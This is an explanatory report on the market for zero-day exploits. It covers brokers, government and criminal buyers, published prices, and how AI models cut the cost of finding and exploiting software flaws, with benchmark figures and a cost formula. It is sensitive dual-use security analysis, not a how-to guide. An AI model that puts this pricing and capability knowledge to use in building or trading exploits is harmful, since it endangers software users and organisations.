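# How AI agents could change the market for zero-day exploits

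## What is a zero-day exploit, and who buys and sells them?

A zero-day exploit is working code, or sometimes only a procedure, that takes advantage of a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't yet patched. The name means that the maker has had zero days to fix the flaw. Intelligence services use these exploits to get into phones and networks, criminals use them to steal from companies, and software makers pay people to report the underlying flaws before either group gets them. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, describes a billion-dollar international industry that has grown up around this work over the past twenty years. Much of the industry is secret, and her account relies largely on about thirty interviews, many of them anonymous, with people who build, buy or make policy on exploits.

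Exploits have stayed valuable because few people can produce good ones and because software makers don't know about the flaws that exploits use. A flaw loses much of its worth once the maker learns of it. AI systems that search code cheaply could affect both conditions, and AI agents could eventually do some of the buying and selling.

### From mistake to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, caused by a programmer's mistake or a weak design, that lets someone do what the software should not allow. It may ship to millions of users without anyone noticing. Finding one usually means reading a great deal of code. The Linux kernel, the core of one widely used operating system, has more than 27 million lines.

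After finding a vulnerability, researchers have to learn whether it is useful to an attacker, whether an exploit for it works reliably or might alert the target, and how many versions of the product it works on. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that the whole job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. They thought thousands of people worldwide can do it, but only a few hundred at most can do it well. Meanwhile, the maker may find and patch the same flaw, so each extra month spent making the exploit more reliable also increases the risk that a patch will make it worthless.

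A single exploit is often not enough against a well-defended target. A modern phone runs its browser in a walled-off area, so an attacker who gets control of the browser still has to break out and then take over the operating system. Each step may need its own vulnerability. Several exploits combined in this way are called an exploit chain. DeSombre Bernsen finds that government customers now prefer to buy whole chains.

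Using an exploit can lead to its discovery and a fix, as happened in July 2025 with a flaw in WinRAR, a program for packing and unpacking compressed files. *Update WinRAR tools now*, a report by the security firm ESET, describes how the firm's researchers noticed a strange file on 18 July and traced it to RomCom, a Russia-aligned hacking group. RomCom was sending fake job applications to financial, manufacturing, defence and logistics companies in Europe and Canada, and the attached files exploited a vulnerability ESET had never seen. ESET leaves open whether RomCom wrote the exploit or acquired it. On 24 July ESET told WinRAR's developer, who had a fix in a test version the same day and released the finished version on 30 July.

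Others also knew about the flaw during those twelve days. A second group started using it a few days after RomCom did, and BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, discovered it independently. People in the trade call an independent discovery like this a rediscovery, or a collision.

The patch turned the zero-day into an n-day, a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch that many users have not installed. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals and nation-state groups are exploiting a six-month old WinRAR defect* (2026) reports that, half a year after the fix, Google had traced attacks to at least three criminal groups, four Russian state groups and one attacker based in China. By then, public tools had made the flaw easy to exploit. The patch ended the flaw's value as a secret, but anyone who had not updated was exposed to more attackers than before.

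### Three outlets for a finder

Someone who finds a vulnerability and does not plan to use it can report it to the software's maker, sell it to a broker or government contractor, or offer it to criminals. Each of these buyers wants something different from the same flaw.

Through a bug bounty, a software maker pays for a report of a flaw. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, note that bounties usually reward responsible disclosure and enough evidence for the maker to act. Demonstrating that the flaw does real harm helps, but the demonstration doesn't need to be stealthy. In return, the finder accepts the programme's rules. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, which cover bounties the company runs for its customers, exclude some kinds of report, and a finder who breaks the rules can lose the reward. Some programmes also require exclusivity.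 Wordfence, which runs a bounty for flaws in other people's WordPress software, takes an exclusive, perpetual licence to the finding when it pays, though it may publish the flaw once a patch exists.

Brokers buy working exploits that nobody else has. According to SecurityWeek, the Dubai-based broker Crowdfense considers only fully functional, top-quality zero-day exploits, and pays the most, in the millions of dollars, for full chains and for exclusive capabilities that no one has reported. Under the buying rules that the American broker Netragard (2010) published, the seller handed over the exploit for testing, signed away all rights to it and to any information about it, and then received the price in three monthly instalments. Brokers do not tell the software's maker about the flaw, because a patch would stop the customer's exploit from working. One exception is the Zero Day Initiative,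 which, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, buys vulnerabilities much as a broker does but passes them to the makers with a deadline for the fix.

Brokers exist largely because government customers are hard to reach. A seller needs either an existing contract to sell through or the name of the right official, and most researchers have neither. They go to a middleman instead, who may sell to another middleman. "You don't necessarily know who will end up using your zero day," DeSombre Bernsen said in a Lawfare podcast interview. Industry participants quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a study of brokers, said that each broker in a chain adds a markup and that some sell one exploit to several customers. Buyers have trouble proving that a seller has done this, because if a supposedly exclusive exploit turns up elsewhere, the seller can say that someone else found the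 same flaw, which does happen.

Contractors work more closely with the government. Large American defence firms such as L3Harris and RTX compete for contracts to supply cyber capabilities, and often subcontract parts of the work to small research companies. Classified contracts require security clearances, and some customers informally restrict the nationality of the people who do the work. The government may buy a single exploit, a year's access to everything a company finds, or a complete spying system that the supplier maintains.

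Exploits need upkeep, so a sale can include payments for ongoing support. The US Department of Justice described such an arrangement in the case of Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor who stole eight exploit components that were for sale only to the US government and select allies. He resold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that provided for an initial payment and then periodic payments for follow-on support. The broker publicly advertises that it resells exploits to various customers, including the Russian government. Williams had access to the contractor's network, which allowed him to break the exclusivity it had promised customers.

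Buyers on criminal forums want quick access to victims' systems. A seller using the name "zeroplayer" began advertising a WinRAR exploit in July 2025, SecurityWeek reports, and also offered zero-days for Office, Windows and VPN products. It is unclear whether the WinRAR exploit used the same flaw as RomCom's. A forum seller needs no clearance or government contacts, and the buyer can't sue if the exploit doesn't work. Exclusivity probably matters less here too, because a criminal campaign can pay off quickly, even if the exploit stays secret for only two months. In August 2025 attackers were exploiting flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their operations, weeks before a patch was available. By late September someone claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion brand was emailing executives at many organisations to say that their data had been stolen.

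### Who the buyers are

The best public data on who uses zero-days comes from a yearly count by Google's threat intelligence group. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 were in products made for organisations rather than individual users. Google identified a confirmed or likely user for 42 of the 90, and The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) breaks those 42 down by type of user.

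| Who exploited the zero-day | Number in 2025 | Favoured targets |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 | Phones and browsers |
| State espionage groups | 15 | Routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network |
| Criminal groups | 9 | Business software |
| Not attributed | 48 | |

Commercial surveillance vendors are private companies that sell spyware. The best-known product is probably Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group. In 2025, for the first time since Google began keeping track, it attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups. Clement Lecigne, a security engineer at Google, told The Record that most of the vendors it follows "primarily sell to nation-states". The zero-days in the first two rows of the table therefore trace back mostly to governments, some of which have their own hackers while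 others buy the whole service. Among the states with their own hackers, China accounts for the most zero-days, with at least ten attributed by Google to groups linked to it.

In the United States, the customers include the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the FBI. Some agencies can build a single exploit into their own tools, while others need a finished product. American agencies put the vulnerabilities they buy through an interagency review, in which officials decide whether to keep a flaw for government use or tell the maker so that it can issue a patch. An agency with an urgent security need can get a waiver.

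Surveillance vendors lead by only three zero-days, and Google could not attribute another 48 to anyone. Google also counts vulnerabilities rather than attacks, so an attack that chains three vulnerabilities adds three to the total. Charrier and colleagues give this as one reason the count for mobile devices rose from 9 to 15. The vendors concentrate on phones, where long chains are common, so this method may well overstate their share. But Google's analysts see the vendors' lead as part of a shift that has been under way for several years, which is better evidence than one year's ranking.

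The total of 90 is also incomplete. Google uses a narrower definition of a zero-day than usual, counting only vulnerabilities that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. This excludes flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them, and exploits that an agency has bought but not yet used. Google can also count only what defenders have detected and disclosed, so the total leaves out the most effective exploits, which nobody has noticed. All 90 vulnerabilities now have patches. Charrier and colleagues think the detection problem is worst for network edge devices, because most cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intrusion, and they consider their count of 14 for such devices probably too low. They are also cautious about interpreting the fall in browsers' share to less than a tenth of the total, since browsers have become harder to attack but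 attackers have also become better at hiding.

The figure of 90 is a minimum for how many zero-days attackers used in a year. It does not directly measure how many were sold, because an attacker may have bought, built or stolen the zero-day they used, and Google usually cannot tell which.

### Where AI agents could come in

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and, if its operator allows it, money. Most current agents consist of a language model connected to other software. The model chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file, receives the result, and then chooses the next action, until it finishes or someone stops it. Besides explaining a certain kind of vulnerability, as an ordinary chatbot could, an agent could search a codebase for examples, test possible ones and write up what it found.

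An agent could find, sell or buy exploits. Agents already help with the finding. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which attributed 271 of the bugs it dealt with for a single release to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. They also warn against treating everything a model finds as the same product. A candidate report is only a claim that a vulnerability may exist, and someone still has to confirm it. Turning a confirmed vulnerability into a chain that works reliably against a hardened phone takes much more work. Easily produced candidate reports help a software maker fix its code if it has the staff to check them, but they are of little direct use to a customer of Crowdfense.

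A selling agent would take an exploit to one of the three outlets, describe it without revealing enough to reproduce it, and agree terms. A buying agent would look for offers, judge them and pay on behalf of a software maker, a broker, an intelligence service or a criminal. Unlike finding an exploit, buying and selling require authority to make commitments and spend money, and some way of trusting the other side.

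Finding flaws and selling them need not go together. Mozilla used a model to find flaws and fixed them without selling anything. A human researcher can also sell a flaw that a model found, and a broker's customer might never learn that a model was involved. AI can therefore change the supply of exploits even if people still make every deal.

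## What does an exploit cost, and what sets the price?

Published exploit prices range from less than $100 on criminal forums to $20 million in a Russian broker's advertisement. Some of that range reflects differences between products, since a hidden way into any current iPhone is a very different product from an attack on an old version of Word. But the figures also mix agreed prices with advertised ones. An invoice records what a buyer agreed to pay, while a broker's price list gives the most the broker might pay for a perfect product, and a forum post gives an anonymous seller's asking price. Offers far outnumber recorded sales because brokers advertise in public and close deals in private.

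### Recorded sales

Court records and leaked invoices are the strongest evidence of price, followed by journalism with named sources, brokers' public offers, and finally forum asking prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, uses a finer version of this ranking. AI agents did part of the compiling, so its figures are only as reliable as the documents behind them. The prices of the five sales in the table come from leaked company files, a Washington Post investigation and a criminal case.

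| Date | What the buyer got | Seller and buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Adobe Flash exploit, non-exclusive | Vitaliy Toropov to Hacking Team | $45,000 |
| 2014 | Windows exploit, exclusive | Vulnerabilities Brokerage International to Hacking Team | $95,000 |
| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive | Netragard to Hacking Team | $80,500 |
| 2016 | Exploit chain for unlocking an iPhone 5C | Azimuth Security to the FBI | $900,000 |
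| Up to 2025 | Eight stolen exploit components | Peter Williams to Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total |

Internal files leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show how far an exploit's price could fall between the first quote and the contract. Netragard had listed its Adobe Reader exploit at $100,000, and the Windows exploit started at $150,000. The seller might not receive the full agreed price either. Toropov's contract split his $45,000 into a first payment of half and two monthly payments of a quarter each. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, told Tech Monitor that Hacking Team could apparently cancel such payments if the exploit turned up in use elsewhere. Under those terms, Toropov would have lost $22,500 if that had happened in the first month.

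These prices are close to the $50,000 to $100,000 that RAND's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* gives for an ordinary exploit. The FBI paid far more for its iPhone exploit chain, which it bought to unlock a single phone in the investigation of the San Bernardino shooting.

The deals revealed by leaks and trials may not be typical. Most of the single-exploit sales with known prices are also more than ten years old, and none in the table is for a full chain against a recent phone. The secret US budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 gave the National Security Agency $25.1 million in total for buying vulnerabilities. At the prices of the time, roughly $40,000 to $250,000 each, that would have bought about 100 to 600 a year.

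### Brokers' offers

Crowdfense raised its rates in 2024. SC Magazine's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* gives a range of $10,000 to $9 million, depending on the product. The 2024 list was still current in early 2026, when TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* surveyed several brokers' public price lists. In the table, a zero-click chain requires no action from the victim, and a one-click chain requires the victim to open something, usually a link.

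| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million |
| Android, zero-click chain | Up to $5 million |
| Safari, one-click chain | $2.5–3.5 million |
| Chrome, one-click chain | $2–3 million |
| Windows, zero-click chain | $1 million |
| WordPress, or the Apache web server | $500,000 |
| Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix network device | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 |

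These are ceilings. Crowdfense's whole programme had a budget of $30 million, enough for only four iPhone chains at the top rate.

The largest offer was probably advertising. In September 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker that the United States has since sanctioned, raised its top price for a phone chain from $200,000 to $20 million. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reports that the firm cited high demand. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, suggested that rivals were paying more than their out-of-date price lists implied. By August 2025, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, Zelenyuk had cut the price to $2.5 million. Such large changes within two years, with no known sale at either price, make these offers weak evidence of what phone chains cost.

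The gap between offers and sales is easy to exaggerate, though. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis (2026) compares the $20 million offer with the roughly $162,000 per exploit that Operation Zero paid Williams. But the offer was for a complete phone chain, and Williams sold components. He had stolen them, so he had no development costs to recover and few other places to sell them. He may also have been due more than he received, since one contract from December 2023 was for $2 million. The case does show that a broker's advertised price is a poor guide to an ordinary deal, but it doesn't show how much a complete iPhone chain would have sold for.

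The final customer pays more than the researcher receives because middlemen take a cut. Two former brokers, Maor Shwartz and a dealer known as "the grugq", have said their commissions were about 15 to 17%. The markup on a complete spying system can be much larger. When Ghana bought Pegasus through a reseller, NSO Group charged the reseller $5.5 million and the reseller charged Ghana $8 million, a markup of 45%.

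Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022), as cited in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, estimate that advertised maximum prices grew 44% a year, enough to double them in just under two years. A rough calculation from the compilation's own figures gives similar rates. Zerodium, an American broker, opened in 2015 with a standing offer of $500,000 for an iPhone exploit chain and $100,000 for an Android one. Compared with those offers, Crowdfense's 2024 maximums imply growth of about 34% a year for iPhone and 54% for Android. Nobody knows whether actual payments grew as fast.

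Offers have also gone down. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its price for one-click iPhone chains "in accordance with market trends" (announcement reproduced in Paganini, 2019). Ellis says the price fell from $1.5 million to $1 million and that Zerodium blamed oversupply. In the same announcement, Zerodium raised its price for a zero-click Android chain to $2.5 million, above the $2 million it offered for iPhone. It had never before paid more for Android. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, thought Android's price had possibly risen because its security was improving faster (*Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before*, 2019). The $2.5 million remained Zerodium's highest public offer until the firm apparently closed in 2025.

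Crowdfense offers surprisingly little for exploits in routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. Its top offer for a Fortinet firewall exploit, which can let a spy into a whole company, is one-seventieth of its top offer for an iPhone exploit. TrendAI finds the same pattern in archived prices from the Nvwa Project, a Chinese buying programme whose website has since disappeared. The programme offered much less for flaws in edge devices than for flaws in phones and computers. TrendAI calls edge exploits underpriced for the access they give, and thinks this helps explain why state hackers favour them.

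An exploit's price depends on how hard it would be to get another one as well as on how useful it is, so a low price is not necessarily a mistake. Ellis notes that makers of edge devices have spent less on defences than Apple and Google have. If a buyer can find or commission another firewall exploit fairly cheaply, they have little reason to pay millions for the one on offer.

### Asking prices on criminal forums

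BI.ZONE, the Russian company that independently found the WinRAR flaw, studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on underground sites from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32% of the offers were for exploits targeting Microsoft products and 15% for exploits targeting WordPress. Remote code execution exploits, which let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance, made up 34% of the offers. Another 27% were for privilege escalation exploits, which turn limited access to a machine into much fuller control. Some deals closed in less than six hours.

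Quick sales suggest eager buyers, but the advertisements are weak evidence of quality. Only a quarter of them claimed that the exploit worked on the current version of the software, which a zero-day buyer would surely want to know. BI.ZONE offers no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports BI.ZONE's finding that 77% of the flaws on sale had never received a public description. Most of those flaws may still be secret, but a flaw that the seller made up would also have no public description.

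Most asking prices on these forums are in the range that Hacking Team paid. Across more than 20 listings from 2023 and 2024, the security firm Kaspersky found average prices of about $100,000 for remote code execution and $60,000 for privilege escalation, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) describes a May 2026 listing that asked $80,000 for an exploit against Joomla, a system for running websites. Two weeks later another seller asked $11,000 for a flaw said to affect about a thousand systems, without naming the product, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026).

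Older prices from the criminal market are much lower, largely because almost all of them are for exploits of flaws that were already public. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) studied 38 packages, containing 89 exploits, advertised on a closed Russian forum between 2010 and 2017. Prices ran from $100 to $8,000, with a median of $1,500, and some packages were rentals. In a sample of 19 advertisements, only one was for a zero-day, and Allodi saw no sign that it sold.

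Buyers on the forum preferred known flaws partly because they could check them. A public flaw has a catalogue number, so a buyer can look up what it does before paying. A seller who describes a secret flaw in the same detail reveals it before being paid. However, the forum's administrators blocked a seller who wanted $3,000 for an exploit of a public Windows flaw, saying the exploit would soon be freely available.

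Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* reports that buyers on underground forums offered about $2,000 for exploits of known flaws (n-days) and more than $10,000 for exploits of unknown ones (zero-days). Secrecy therefore raised the price at least fivefold, even among criminals, who need it less than spies do. Some n-day exploits cost far less than $2,000, with some for Word selling at $100 and some for JavaScript at $40.

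### Why one flaw can be worth nothing or millions

Mark Dowd co-founded Azimuth, the company that sold the FBI its iPhone exploit chain, and has given several talks on what makes a flaw valuable. Ellis builds on those talks to argue that a flaw's value depends on the buyer. It equals what that buyer expects to gain from lasting access to targets, minus the costs of finding the flaw, combining it with others and keeping the resulting exploit working. The buyer also has to allow for the chance that someone will detect the exploit, patch the flaw or find it independently. Ellis offers this as a way of thinking about price and gives no figures.

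*What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) concludes that the same defect may be worth almost nothing or millions, depending on who can use it. Suppose a browser chain needs three exploits and a broker will pay $3 million for the whole chain. A researcher who holds only one of the three has nothing to sell that broker. A company that already holds the other two could pay almost $3 million for the missing one and still make a profit. If an update then breaks one of the company's two exploits, the researcher's exploit is worth very little again, even though it still works.

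Much confusion about prices comes from comparing payments for different stages of this work. A bounty pays for a flaw, Crowdfense's top rates pay for a finished exploit chain, and a spyware company's customer pays for access to people's phones. A surveillance vendor can spread the cost of one chain over many government customers, so it can afford a price that no single police force would pay.

Reach and reliability affect an exploit's price at every stage. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux exploit to a US agency. The agency would have paid $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, but paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered him $10,000. WordPress exploits show the effect of reach. Crowdfense offers $500,000 for an exploit against WordPress itself, while nearly all the WordPress advertisements in BI.ZONE's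 study were for exploits against other companies' add-ons, which run on only some WordPress sites.

Spy agencies and other buyers who want to stay hidden value stealth most. Ellis argues that an exploit the target detects is worse than worthless to a spy agency, because investigators may trace the attacker and learn to recognise similar tools. Buyers pay for exclusivity partly because each additional user makes discovery more likely. In 2024 a forum seller asked half a bitcoin, then about $30,000, for a Fortinet exploit and twice that for sole ownership.

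The exploit then has to keep working as the product is updated. Dowd counted the parts needed to take full control of an iPhone and found about five in 2015 and about ten by 2019, as Apple added defences. If each part had a 95% chance of surviving a given software update, independently of the others, a chain of five would survive 77% of updates and a chain of ten only 60%. The 95% is made up, but the longer chain would break more often at any figure below 100%. Ellis claims, without giving data, that on the best-defended products, upkeep costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of a chain's first use. His claim fits the support payments in Williams's contracts and suggests that part of a multi-million-dollar price pays for future work.

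A buyer's alternatives limit all of these prices. Criminals can buy ready-made access to a company's network from initial access brokers. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that the brokers' asking prices rose in the second half of 2025. Ellis puts the price of a hijacked cloud account at around $5,000. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, according to a US indictment. Old flaws cost even less, and TrendAI's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk* finds that criminals still profit from them.

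Governments use substitutes too. The Chinese hacking campaign known as Salt Typhoon breached nine American telephone carriers, which gave the hackers people's communications and locations without an exploit chain for anyone's phone. But a carrier can't supply everything stored on a phone or read messages that the phone encrypts. An intelligence service that needs that data from a careful person's up-to-date iPhone, without the owner noticing, may have no cheaper option than an exploit chain.

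## How cheaply can AI find and exploit unknown flaws?

Exploit chains are expensive partly because a small number of skilled people spend months on each one. AI models now do some of this work for tens of dollars an attempt. In early 2026 Anthropic spent less than $20,000 using its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search cost less than a quarter of what Hacking Team once paid for a single Windows exploit, and it found several dozen flaws, including one that had been in the code for 27 years.

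The comparison is misleading because Anthropic paid to find flaws, while Hacking Team bought a working exploit. Most published figures about AI and hacking cover only one stage of the work, and the other stages can cost more.

### Five stages and their costs

Pesoli and colleagues divide the work into five stages, from a model's first suspicion to a finished fix.

| Stage | Symbol | What the money pays for |
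|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | CG | Running the model, plus computers and storage |
| Validation | CV | Reproducing each suspected flaw and removing duplicates |
| Proving impact | CI | Working out whether an attacker could do harm with it |
| Packaging a fix | CR | Writing tests, a patch and an explanation for reviewers |
| Triage | CT | The recipient's time to prioritise, review and release the fix |

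The total cost is the sum of the costs of the five stages. Pesoli and colleagues designed the model for defenders. An attacker also pays for the first three stages but skips the last two. The attacker then has to turn proof that a flaw is dangerous into an exploit that works reliably and goes unnoticed.

The cost of one validated finding depends on the first two stages:

Cost per validated finding = (CG + CV) / (Nc × πs)

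Nc is the number of candidate reports, and πs is the fraction that are genuine security vulnerabilities, so the bottom of the formula is the number of genuine vulnerabilities. CG is the number of runs multiplied by the average price of a run, plus the cost of tools. Model makers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cost $5 per million tokens it read and $25 per million it wrote. CV is the number of candidates multiplied by the hours needed to check each one and by the checker's hourly cost.

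False alarms add to CV but not to the number of genuine vulnerabilities, so a cheap model that produces many false alarms can cost more per finding than an expensive model that produces few. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost per exploitable finding by adding CI to the formula's numerator and multiplying its denominator by πe, the fraction of genuine vulnerabilities that are exploitable. The formula only adds up costs and gives no estimate of what a buyer would pay.

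### What the searches found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenBSD search as a thousand runs of the model, which works out at less than $20 a run. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" findings to mean 24 to 48, which puts the cost of each at no more than $833 if there were 24, or $417 if there were 48. But these figures cover only CG. Anthropic hasn't published how many findings were duplicates or too minor to matter, or how many hours people spent checking them. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic couldn't have known in advance which run would find it, so it had to pay for the others too.

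That flaw was the most serious one in the search, and it lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine remotely. A crash could do real damage to a company, but it wouldn't help a spy read someone's messages. A similar search of FFmpeg, software that many websites use to process video, cost about $10,000. The flaws it found include a 16-year-old one that Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to exploit. The ages of these flaws mean little because, as Pesoli and colleagues point out, an old flaw may sit in code that no attacker can reach, or someone may have known about it privately for years.

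Firefox provides better data on how many reports reveal vulnerabilities. Over two weeks in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities, or about one for every five reports. Fourteen of the vulnerabilities were of high severity. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports described real bugs, so presumably most of the other 90 were ordinary defects with no effect on security.

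The cost of this search isn't public, so Pesoli and colleagues guess that the model cost $5,000 to $20,000 and that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour would spend half an hour to two hours on each report. Checking 112 reports would then cost $5,600 to $56,000. Putting both amounts into the formula gives roughly $480 to $3,450 per vulnerability. A free model would lower that to about $250 to $2,550, a cut of roughly half on the low guesses but only about a quarter on the high ones.

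Checking is getting cheaper too. Many of the flaws in these searches are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Standard testing tools catch such an error as it happens, so a model can confirm its own finding by running the program. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg. Mozilla's early experiments with models as code reviewers raised too many false alarms to be practical, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement since then to better models and to software that lets a model build and run a test for each suspected flaw. Half an hour of expert time per report is therefore probably too high an estimate for memory errors. It is more reasonable for logic flaws, where the program does what its code says but the code lets in someone it should keep out, because there is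 no crash for a testing tool to detect.

Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In 2025 Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, only 41 of which came from outside reports. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla doesn't say what the model cost or how many hours its staff worked, so the cost per bug can't be calculated.

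The better model explains only part of the increase. Opus 4.6 had found 22 security bugs for Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla figure quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, so the number rose twelvefold in two releases. But Mozilla had also built an automated system that ran many searches in parallel. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. It couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them, because spending on searches had surged at the same time.

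Nobody knows how many of the 180 high-severity bugs an attacker could have exploited. Mozilla gives that rating to memory errors that ordinary browsing can trigger, and it generally doesn't build an exploit to check. When deciding what to fix, it sensibly assumes that any of them might be exploitable with enough effort.

A single bug usually wouldn't be enough, because Firefox runs web pages in an isolated process called a sandbox. Several of the bugs Mozilla has described help only someone who has already taken over that process. Mozilla's logs also show the model repeatedly trying to escape the sandbox with a method that had worked for human researchers in earlier years. It failed each time because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design.

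### From a flaw to an exploit

At the start of 2026, models were much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In an Anthropic experiment that Pesoli and colleagues cite, Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox bugs. The attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each. Both worked only in a test version of Firefox without some of the defences that the ordinary browser has.

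When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost. If the total was again $4,000, each exploit cost about $22, or about $110 if the total was five times as much. These figures are only illustrations, but in either case the cost of this stage fell more than tenfold within months. A usable browser exploit would cost more, because these exploits attacked one component of Firefox on its own and used flaws that the testers already had.

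Results against fully defended systems were mixed. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and within several hours had written an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of certain servers. No human helped after the first request. But FreeBSD was an unusually easy target, because the defences that normally stop this kind of attack didn't cover that piece of code. On Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

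Success was also rare when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on many open-source programs. The model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points and took complete control of the program in ten cases, while earlier models had never done so. If each run cost $20, as Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD did, each of those ten successes would have cost about $14,000, although these runs may well have been shorter and cheaper.

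Newer models score higher on ExploitGym, a test built from 898 flaws that software makers have already fixed. The model receives a flaw and has to produce a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two results in the table, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces the rest from OpenAI.

| Model | ExploitGym success rate |
|---|---|
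| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |

The first two models had a two-hour limit and faced targets with some defences switched off. OpenAI may have used different conditions, so small differences mean little. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it evaluated together with Fable 5.1, did substantially better than Opus 5 on this test and several others.

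Tests like this don't measure the search for a flaw, because someone has already found it. Pesoli and colleagues argue that a buyer learns little about the cost of discovery from seeing a model reproduce a known flaw, because that cost depends on how much time and money the model uses to find the right part of the code without guidance.

Models may also have memorized old flaws during training. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview gained control in 21 cases, and GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memorization may have inflated Astra's score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different known flaw from memory.

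OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, too late for Astra to have learned about them in training. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time, against 11.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze. Astra used about 75,000 tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly 140,000, according to ThaiCERT. At Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, 75,000 tokens would cost less than $2, not counting input. During the test, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits.

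### What an ordinary attacker could afford

The companies that make these models can afford to run them thousands of times. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a security firm that sells AI vulnerability discovery, describes a test of seven models available to anyone with a credit card. The target was one critical V8 flaw that wasn't in their training data. No model could find it in May 2026. In July one found it for $43, and in September one found it for $4.24, in 13 minutes. Xint also mentions a failed attempt that took 25 hours and cost $350, eight months before the $4.24 result. That would be around January if the later result is from September, so it may not be the May failure.

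The price fell tenfold in two months, but Xint measured the price of finding one flaw that it had chosen and already knew about. The testers knew which program to search and could recognise a correct answer. A real attacker would also pay for searches that find nothing and for checking wrong answers. The $4.24 is therefore more comparable to the $50 for the successful OpenBSD run than to the $20,000 for the whole search.

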